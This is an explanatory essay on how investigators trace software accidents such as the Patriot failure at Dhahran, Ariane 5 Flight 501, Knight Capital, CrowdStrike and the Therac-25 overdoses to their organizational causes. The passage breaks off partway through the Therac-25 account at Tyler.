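# What software accident investigations reveal about organizations that build unsafe automation

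## How investigators separate a software defect from its organizational causes

When software contributes to a death, a lost spacecraft or a wrongful conviction, investigators usually find two kinds of explanation. One is a particular fault, such as a number that a computer rounded badly or a sensor signal that a program misread. The other is a set of decisions by the people who specified the software, tested it, released it and kept it in service. Investigators in aviation, medicine, spaceflight and defence have produced accounts of both kinds for decades, and in 2025 and 2026 the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published reports on their own failures. The two kinds are hard to tell apart because investigating bodies use the same words in different senses, and only some of them can compel a company to hand over its records.

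### What counts as a software accident

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has studied software and safety since the 1980s, defines an accident in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (2019) as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, including a failed mission as well as death, injury, pollution and property damage. A software accident is one in which the software's behaviour was among the causes, though usually the software did not malfunction. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson points out that software does not wear out or stop at random as a valve does. It does what its developers intended, but that behaviour turns out to be unsafe in the system around it. She traces most software-related losses to the requirements, which state what the software must do. The requirements either rest on a wrong or incomplete assumption about the machinery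 and the software's job in controlling it, or omit a condition that later occurs.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on arrival in 1999 can probably be traced to an omission in the software requirements. Each landing leg had a sensor to detect touchdown, and engineers knew that these sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The requirements did not mention this, so the programmers did not account for it. In the most likely reconstruction, recounted in Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the software registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

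Leveson gives no count to support her claim that most software-related accidents do not come from coding errors. Leveson and Turner (1993) made the same judgement in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, where they called that radiation-therapy machine unusual for having real coding errors. But two of the five spacecraft accidents in Leveson's own study began with something closer to a slip. In one, an engineer entered a wrong constant, and in the other, a file used English units instead of metric. It is safer to rely on her narrower claim that all five accidents resulted from software doing something wrong, rather than from hardware or software failing to operate. She includes even the European rocket Ariane 5, which was lost on its first flight in 1996 after its main and backup guidance computers both shut themselves down. She counts it because their designers had built them to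 shut down in that situation.

### The layers of cause

By 2003, NASA's guidelines and training courses contained several conflicting definitions of "root cause". NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) attempted to settle on one, using a blown fuse as its running example. Replacing the fuse brings the lights back on, and repairing the short circuit that blew it makes that wire safe. But if the wire decayed because managers budgeted too little for maintenance, other wires will decay too.

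The proximate defect is the specific fault in code, requirements or design that set off the accident. An organizational cause is a decision, incentive, structure or habit that allowed people to make the defect, miss it or leave it in service. NASA classes most organizational causes as root causes and tells analysts to keep asking why until they reach one, run out of data, or meet a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct. The last of these limits is practical, since the chain of causes continues beyond what the agency can act on.

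"Contributing factor" has two meanings. NASA defines it as something that may have helped cause the accident but whose removal alone would not have prevented it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules for air accident investigations, requires only that removing the factor would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. A missing paragraph in a manual could easily meet ICAO's definition even if it is unclear whether it meets NASA's.

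A probable cause is an investigating board's formal statement of what caused an accident. *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argues against such findings on the grounds that journalists often read nothing else in a report of several hundred pages, and that the word "cause" turns into blame. The federation has an interest here, since these findings often name pilots. Still, investigators in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand and several other countries have dropped the word "cause" or never used it.

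Investigators look beyond the defect to its organizational causes because accidents seldom repeat in the same form. Leveson argues that the events closest to a loss are usually unique to it, while weaknesses such as complacency, poor reporting and production pressure recur across many losses in an organization or an industry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, warns that when investigators stop at the broken part and the person closest to the failure, they recommend fixing the part and retraining or replacing the person, and little else changes.

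Most definitions of cause that investigators use depend on whether the accident would still have happened without the factor in question. For a defect in code, an engineer can often answer this by calculation or by running the corrected program, but nobody can rerun a company with a larger safety budget. Claims about organizational causes are therefore generally weaker than claims about defects. Investigators who already know the outcome are also likely to find organizational causes too easily.

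### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a sixteen-page report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, explains why and covers every layer of the case.

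After a Patriot radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should appear next and examines only that region, called the range gate. The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer converted to a real number in registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth counted. The error grew with every tenth, 36,000 times an hour, for as long as the system stayed on.

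| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A third of a second matters because the target moves so fast. GAO's distances imply that the missile travelled about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud elsewhere. Army officials told GAO that a Patriot loses its target once the gate has shifted by 50 percent, which happens after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had run for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted by five times that amount and the radar was searching for the missile in the wrong place.

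The designers had not been careless, given how they expected the Patriot to be used. They built it for Europe, to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and they expected crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection. After four hours of continuous operation, the same error would displace the gate by roughly nine metres for such a target. In the Gulf, the Army left its batteries running in fixed positions and used them against missiles more than twice as fast.

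The Army learned of the drift two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews recorded their systems' performance, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders would shut a Patriot down. On February 11, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift in the range gate after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 percent after twenty hours, but officials did not calculate this. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch. They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21, they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how many hours that meant. Turning the system off and on again would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds.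 The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

The proximate defect is the conversion of time in a short register. The vague message meets NASA's test for a root cause, since an instruction to restart every eight hours, if crews had followed it, would have kept the Scud inside the gate. The refusal of data recorders looks more like a contributing factor. American recordings might have exposed the drift sooner, but the Project Office had the Israeli recordings in time and misjudged what they meant for other crews. Both judgements are only about whether the battery would have tracked the Scud, because GAO's findings don't establish that it would then have destroyed it. GAO used none of these labels. A House subcommittee chairman had asked whether a software problem was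 involved, what it was and what the Army had done about it, and GAO's headline answer was a software problem. The organizational causes appear in GAO's narrative, but readers have to piece them together.

### Who investigates, and with what access

GAO had good access. Its staff interviewed the officials who maintained the software, read the assembly-language programs and redid the key calculations behind the correction. They checked the facts with officials but did not show the Defense Department the draft. A legislature's investigators can often get this much access to an agency that the legislature funds and oversees. They investigate for the purpose of oversight, and a politician asks the question they answer.

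Independent safety boards choose their own questions. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas, enter property, copy records and decide alone how to test the evidence (NTSB, 2022). They do not determine blame or liability. The board has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents a year, according to NTSB's *The Party System*, so it enlists manufacturers and operators as "parties" that supply technical staff. Parties help to gather and check facts, but they may not send lawyers and take no part in analysing the evidence or writing the report. They must also hand over the findings of any internal review prompted by the accident. This arrangement protects the board's judgement better than its access to facts, particularly with software, because the people who best understand the code tend to work for the company that wrote it.

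Sometimes the agency that failed convenes the inquiry. Investigators then have easy access, but the risk is that the agency also writes their mandate. NASA convened the Columbia board, whose members widened their mandate at the outset to cover history, budgets and organization. Their executive summary, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, gave those causes as much weight as the physical one. By contrast, Leveson found that several of the official reports on the five spacecraft accidents she studied blamed software without examining why the developers made the error, so she had to look for the reasons elsewhere.

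Courts can compel testimony under oath, but they do so to settle liability or guilt, and evidence that does not bear on the dispute may never come out. A statutory public inquiry has similar powers but is not held to settle liability or guilt. The British inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon accounting software, chaired by a retired judge, could demand documents and witnesses but could not rule on anyone's liability.

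Academics have no investigative powers. For the Therac-25, which no official body ever investigated as an accident, Leveson and Turner worked from regulators' documents, internal memos, letters and depositions from lawsuits. Readers cannot check much of their account because many of these sources are not public. However, neither had an employer or client in the case to protect.

A company that investigates itself, or pays someone to do it, has ready access to the logs, the code and the staff. But customers, regulators and perhaps plaintiffs will read the report, and the company has a good reason to stop at the proximate defect, which it can announce that it has fixed. Admissions that hurt the company are more credible than its reassurances. The main difficulty is that outsiders can't see what the report leaves out.

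### What the accident theorists hold

Definitions sort causes into layers without explaining why capable organizations leave known weaknesses in place. Six bodies of theory try to.

In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner described disasters as the end of a long incubation period. During that period, events that contradict an organization's beliefs about its hazards accumulate, and those beliefs lead people to overlook or misread them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) places Turner's "failures of foresight" near the start of the tradition it applies to AI companies.

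The psychologist James Reason pictured an organization's defences as successive layers, each with holes, like slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes line up. Front-line errors open some holes briefly. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, come from decisions by designers and managers and may stay open for years. Kroll, Smart and colleagues object in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that the model treats failure as random. The objection applies more to the Swiss cheese image than to Reason's latent conditions, since one bad management decision can open holes in several layers at once.

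The American sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some accidents are "normal", meaning that the system's design makes them inevitable. They occur in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can follow, with tight coupling, where a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices can increase the risk, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

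Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights that returned safely, and with each return the damage looked more acceptable. This is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from safety norms because nothing bad has yet followed. Barkett and colleagues stress that the theory does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith, since the managers who approved the launch believed it was safe. Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", a lack of communication between the layers of an organization. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) lists this as compounding the problem.

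Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, argued that managers seeking lower costs and staff seeking less effort, both for ordinary reasons, together move daily practice toward the boundary of safe operation, which people discover by crossing it. Researchers in Leveson's field have adopted the idea, and MIT lecture notes on her method describe whole organizations migrating toward accidents under cost and productivity pressure.

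Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe while its controllers, human or automatic, keep its behaviour within certain constraints. Each controller acts on a model of the current state of what it controls, and needs feedback to keep that model up to date. Accidents happen when the controls cannot enforce the constraints, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality. In the Dhahran case, both the computer and the Project Office had faulty models. The computer's value for the time was wrong, and the Project Office misjudged how long crews left their systems running.

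## Reusing software and assumptions from an earlier system

The Patriot's designers made assumptions that were reasonable for Europe, and the Army still relied on them when it deployed the system in the Gulf. A reuse assumption is the belief that a component, or the evidence for its safety, stays valid in a new system or setting. Engineers can hardly avoid such assumptions, because nobody writes every system from scratch. The term covers at least three beliefs: that the new environment is like the old one, that unused code is harmless, and that past success is evidence about a new release. All three contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5.

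### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European Space Agency (ESA) launched the Ariane 5 for the first time on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana. Within 40 seconds of main engine ignition, the rocket veered off course and broke up. It was carrying the four Cluster scientific satellites, which Furniss, a reporter for *Flight International*, valued at more than $500 million. ESA and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which reported about five weeks after starting work. The technical findings in the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) are unusually secure, and even critics who reject the Board's conclusions rely on them. Searchers recovered both guidance units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, engineers read out their memories, and a simulation with the real flight path reproduced the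 failure.

The Ariane 5 rocket measured its position in the air with an inertial reference system, a set of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. This unit sent its readings to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active one failed. The units' design, especially the software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

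Before launch, an inertial unit works out which way is down and which way is north by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation while the rocket stands still. Its software treats any other movement as sensor error, so the calculation is meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, in case controllers halted the countdown in the last few seconds. Controllers could then restart the countdown without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more and might have made them miss a short launch window. The feature was over ten years old, and they had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. Its engineers kept the feature for commonality with Ariane 4, and the Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

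On Ariane 5, the alignment function therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight. One of its results, horizontal bias, indicates the precision of the alignment and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the software tried to convert the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion raised an error. The computer then reported a failure, stored a record of it and shut down, as its specification required for any error of this kind.

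The standby unit had done the same thing about 0.05 seconds earlier, in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle, because it was processing the same motion with the same software. The main computer therefore had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data showing a large deviation. To correct this deviation, which had not occurred, the main computer swung the nozzles of the two boosters, and then of the main engine, to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow. Aerodynamic loads tore the boosters from the main stage, and their separation triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

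### Why the protection and the test were missing

The immediate cause was the unprotected conversion, but the engineers had looked for this kind of error. They had set a target of 80 percent for the computer's maximum workload, which left too little capacity to protect every conversion. They analysed each operation that could raise an error, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were right about horizontal bias for Ariane 4, because it could not reach the limit on that rocket's flight path.

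The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and no justification for it in the source code. The project's documentation was so large that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption. Project partners at several contractual levels had made the decision jointly, and they had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference system.

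That agreement largely explains why the supplier never tested the unit against Ariane 5's countdown and flight path, which the specification did not mention. The supplier did test it rigorously against heat, vibration and other physical conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 demanded. Engineers cannot reproduce the accelerations of a launch on a bench, but they can feed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable rotates it, and the Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

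There was another opportunity at the lead contractor's simulation facility, where engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight. In a closed loop, the main computer's commands change the simulated flight, which in turn changes the next sensor readings. Much of the equipment in these tests was real, but software models stood in for the two inertial units. The original plan had included the real units, and the project dropped them in 1992 for four reasons:

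- They would already have qualified fully on their own.
- The facility could not generate artificial signals precise enough to test navigation.
- Engineers could simulate failures only with a model.
- The units worked on a one-millisecond cycle and the facility on a six-millisecond cycle, which complicated the connection.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought they missed the purpose of a system test, which is to check whether the parts work together in this application. A less precise simulation with the real units would have served that purpose better. John Creland, the Cluster project manager, told Furniss that management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to use the Ariane 4 equipment. The Board reports no such refusal, and Creland had just lost four satellites, so his remark is weak evidence of how the project made the decision.

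### The dispute over the lesson

Engineers have mostly accepted this sequence of events but disagreed about which error mattered most. The Inquiry Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial reference system, which inadequate analysis and testing had failed to reveal. The Board thought the decision to shut down the processor finally caused the flight to fail, and traced that decision to a culture of preparing only for random hardware failures. Switching to an identical unit makes sense when a chip burns out, but not when the design is wrong, because both units have the same flaw. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error, and that engineers assume software is faulty until accepted methods show it is correct. In its press release *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised to act on every recommendation, while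 noting that the report did not implicate the system architecture.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) call this a "reuse specification error" in *Design by Contract*. They recommend that programmers state in the code what must be true before a routine runs, in this case that the horizontal bias does not exceed a maximum. Anyone who reuses the routine must satisfy that condition. They think this would probably have prevented the crash. Testing might have revealed a violation. The check could also have stayed on in flight, although they concede that the computer's limited capacity probably ruled this out. Above all, they argue, any competent reviewer would have compared the condition with the new rocket and seen that it did not hold. Meyer had a commercial interest, since he designed Eiffel, the programming language the article promotes.

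Garlington, who had written flight-control software for military aircraft, argued in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) that the Ariane engineers might never have written the condition Jézéquel and Meyer proposed, because they had judged the overflow practically impossible. The printed version would not have worked either. It expects an integer, but the error occurred earlier, during the conversion of a floating-point number to an integer. It also sets no lower limit, so it would accept a negative number too large to convert. Those errors are easy to fix, but a more serious problem is that the supplier's reviewers had no Ariane 5 trajectory to compare the condition with. The condition would have helped in testing only if someone had supplied inputs that violated it. A violation in flight would have raised an exception, and the specification required the processor to shut down after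 any exception.

Garlington argues that an integrated test would have exposed the fault without any change to the code. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for contracts, because engineers later reproduced the failure by running the software with the actual trajectory, whereas nobody can rerun a review to see what the reviewers would have noticed. Jézéquel and Meyer still have a point about documentation, since the Board concluded that stating the unit's limits in its specification would have helped to identify the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. But both remedies required the trajectory data, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the specification.

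Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at France's INRIA, argues in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that this was a failure of system engineering, the work of dividing a system into parts and specifying what each part must do, rather than a software failure. He points out that the programmers correctly implemented the specification they received. How much room the horizontal bias needs depends on how fast the rocket moves, which is a question of physics that a programmer cannot settle. The rocket would have failed in the same way if engineers had built the same conversion into a chip. Le Lann adds that no number of identical units would have saved the flight, because the same design fault would have stopped them all.

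Le Lann's later paper, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, attributes the loss to a single root cause: nobody had recorded that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. The "Ariane 4.5" of the title is an imaginary rocket, halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, that would have needed this alignment. Flights 502 and 503 flew with the alignment function switched off after lift-off.

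Le Lann's diagnosis fits Leveson's view that most software-related losses begin in the requirements, but the claim that there was one root cause is less convincing. Switching off the alignment function, protecting the conversion, or letting the units continue after an error would each have saved Flight 501. Each remedy leaves different weaknesses. With the alignment function off, for example, the next unforeseen exception could still have shut down both units. Le Lann was also promoting a method in which engineers prove a system's design correct before they build it. The claim that this method would have led engineers to ask the right questions is as hard to test as the claim for contracts.

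Commentators also disagree about management. Roger Bonnet, who headed ESA's space-programmes office, told Furniss that the Board's findings showed faulty programme management. Jézéquel and Meyer took the same findings as evidence that the problem was technical and the management sound. The Board praised the programme's engineering but also asked for clearer authority and closer cooperation among the partners. On either reading, the agreement to omit the trajectory was an organizational cause, because several companies and agencies made it together and it removed the information that a programmer, reviewer or tester would have needed to find the defect.

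### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the order's findings (SEC, 2013).

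Knight's order router filled a customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the count reached the customer's total. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter elsewhere in the router's code, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was filled. They did not retest Power Peg after the change.

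In the summer of 2012, Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated it. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

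From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but nothing passed this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares.

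Senior staff saw a huge position building in one account as the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display it, and Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused the flag to start Power Peg on those servers too.

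The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. Both conclusions seem right, because each fault was specific and a competent person would probably have seen it. The SEC's order is less informative about why Knight worked this way. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code, but the group responsible for the router did not. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It tightened the controls on that system without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

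### CrowdStrike, 2024

The security company CrowdStrike installs a program called a sensor on its customers' computers. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, an update to the sensor crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). CrowdStrike published its own explanation in *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

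The update contained only patterns for the sensor to compare with activity on the computer, so that CrowdStrike could respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code. In February 2024, the company introduced a template for patterns that detect misuse of the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This made no difference as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then did not need to read the missing value. All the automated tests used a wildcard there, as did the first several updates sent to customers. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific match in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

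CrowdStrike had a separate program to check updates, but that program also relied on the definition with 21 fields. It therefore shared the error that made the update dangerous and passed it, much as Ariane's standby unit failed for the same reason as the active one. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template with a single test pattern and released further patterns without first running each one through the sensor. Earlier releases had gone well, so this testing appeared to be enough.

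CrowdStrike also did not release such updates in stages. The crash came the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant kind of activity, so releasing the update to a small group of machines first would probably have revealed the problem quickly. The company has since introduced staged release, given customers control over when they receive updates, and begun to test every new pattern. New versions of the sensor itself already went through much heavier testing, including a Microsoft certification programme. CrowdStrike stresses that the patterns are configuration data and not code, which is probably why it checked them less, although a bad pattern could crash a computer just as bad code could. The company's six findings cover code, tests and release procedures, but not who decided that staging was unnecessary, or why.

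### What each assumption would need to be true

The assumption that the environment is the same is in principle the easiest to check, because engineers can list the conditions a component depends on and compare them with the new setting. But the condition that matters may be one nobody thought to list, such as horizontal velocity on Ariane 4 or running time on the Patriot. Testing under the new conditions avoids this problem, because testers do not need to know in advance which condition will cause trouble. The same assumption is at issue in the Therac-25, which reused code from earlier machines, and in MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a military predecessor.

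Unused code is harmless only if nothing can start it, or if someone keeps it working as the system around it changes. Ariane's alignment function had no purpose after lift-off but ran anyway. The Inquiry Board recommended that no software function run in flight unless it is needed, which would have prevented the accident. That rule would not have protected Knight, because Power Peg was already not supposed to run. Deleting old code also has risks. Power Peg sat unused for nine years without causing damage, and caused the loss only when Knight tried to replace it and reused its flag for the new code.

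Past success is evidence about a new release only if a faulty component would probably have failed by now. In terms of probability, a record of success changes the odds that a component is sound by the ratio

P(success | sound) / P(success | faulty).

The horizontal bias could not overflow on Ariane 4's path, so successful flights were equally likely whether or not the conversion was protected. They were therefore no evidence of protection, and a thousand more would not have changed that. The same is true of CrowdStrike's earlier updates, which all had a wildcard in the 21st field. Successful use did provide evidence about faults that the old conditions could trigger, which is why reuse is often sensible. AI developers face the same problem when they carry safety evidence from one model to the next.

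Staged release can provide better evidence, but only if each stage exercises what is new. Knight installed its code in stages on successive days, but the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August. Until then, the firm had not processed any of the orders that would start Power Peg on the eighth server.

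## Trusting the software over the people who reported harm

The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, reused code that had caused no known injuries on earlier models. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, while the manufacturer told one hospital after another that an overdose was impossible. In Britain, the Post Office insisted for nearly twenty years that its Horizon accounting system was reliable and prosecuted people who ran its branches for losses that had never occurred. Both systems had defects that engineers could have found much sooner if the organizations had taken the first complaints seriously.

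### A machine without independent safeguards

An independent safeguard still works when the main system or another safeguard has failed. The Therac-25's predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, had several. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, and the French firm CGR built them by adding a computer to older accelerators that clinics had already used without one. The computer made the machines more convenient to use, and the original safety hardware stayed in place. The Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored its electron beam, and it had mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam unless the equipment was in the correct position.

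AECL designed the Therac-25 alone, for computer control from the start. Leveson and Turner recount that it relied on the computer to monitor the hardware and chose not to duplicate all the interlocks from earlier machines. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code. AECL's engineers also borrowed routines from the Therac-20, apparently without the quality assurance manager knowing.

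The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. A rotating turntable placed the right equipment in the beam's path. In the electron position, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In the X-ray position, the electrons struck a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter. The filter absorbed so much that the accelerator had to supply about 100 times the current it used for electron treatment. A third position held a mirror for aiming with ordinary light while the beam was off. If the accelerator fired at X-ray strength with the turntable in the electron or mirror position, there was no filter to weaken the beam. The software both moved the turntable and checked its position.

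In March 1983, AECL carried out a hazard analysis, a systematic study of how a system could cause harm. The company left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing and field use had reduced them, and considered only computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances. It also assumed that software does not wear out, which is true but irrelevant to errors present from the start. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. The quality assurance manager later told customers that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

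Operators had little way of noticing a dangerous fault. Many error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. When the program classed a fault as minor, the machine paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing the P key, up to five times in a row. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had stopped paying much attention to these messages because most had nothing to do with patient safety. Her training had also given her the impression that the machine had too many safety mechanisms to overdose anyone.

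### The first three overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 1,000 rads to the whole body can be fatal, although a small area can survive more. The doses below are estimates because the faulty machines' output varied widely when clinics later reproduced the errors.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
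| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of her cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, skin grafts, minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
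| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reproduction | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose |

In Marietta, the patient felt intense heat and told the technician that he had burned her. He replied that this was not possible. About two weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching patch of reddened skin on her back, as though a burn had passed through her body. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later its engineers told him that it could not. The company received notice of the patient's lawsuit in November 1985, according to Still, but did not investigate. Its quality assurance manager later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that AECL had not known of the injury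 until March 1986, "although some rather odd questions had been posed" by Still.

AECL did investigate the second overdose, at Hamilton. The machine there had stopped five times while displaying "no dose", and the operator had pressed P after each of the first four stops. AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position. When its engineers simulated a bad switch, they found that a single wrong signal could leave the computer unable to determine the turntable's position. They redesigned the signals so that any one switch could fail harmlessly. AECL then told hospitals that the change had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

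AECL had no sound basis for this number. Its tests of the switch were inconclusive, and it admitted to the FDA that it could only suspect the cause. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have combined the failure probability of a switch with those of the other interlocks. Even if that calculation was correct, it applied only to switch failure, which nobody had shown to be the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injury resembled those in the 1987 accident at Yakima.

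Others asked AECL for protection that did not depend on finding the cause. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a sensor that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator requested an independent interlock of this kind in November 1985. The clinic's lawyer made the same request in January 1986 and reported four further incidents with the turntable. AECL did not install one. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment, so that the operator could not resume it by pressing P. AECL instead reduced the retries allowed from five to three. Its letter to four American clinics told them to check the turntable by eye but did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

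The hospital at Yakima received the modified machine in September 1985. In December, a patient there developed a burn in parallel stripes. The staff ruled out her chemotherapy, then X-rayed her heating pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes. They wrote to AECL, whose technical support supervisor answered that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage. He gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. In a report quoted by Leveson and Turner, its physicist later explained that the staff had not suspected the machine because AECL had claimed a 100,000-fold improvement in safety, a figure it had given without support after the Hamilton accident.

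### Tyler and the editing fault

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler entered a prescription and noticed that she had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and turned on the beam. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a delivered dose of 6 units out of 202. She pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

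The chambers that measured the dose were the only instrument that might have revealed an overdose. The beam was so intense that it saturated them, and the display gave a reassuring reading of an underdose.

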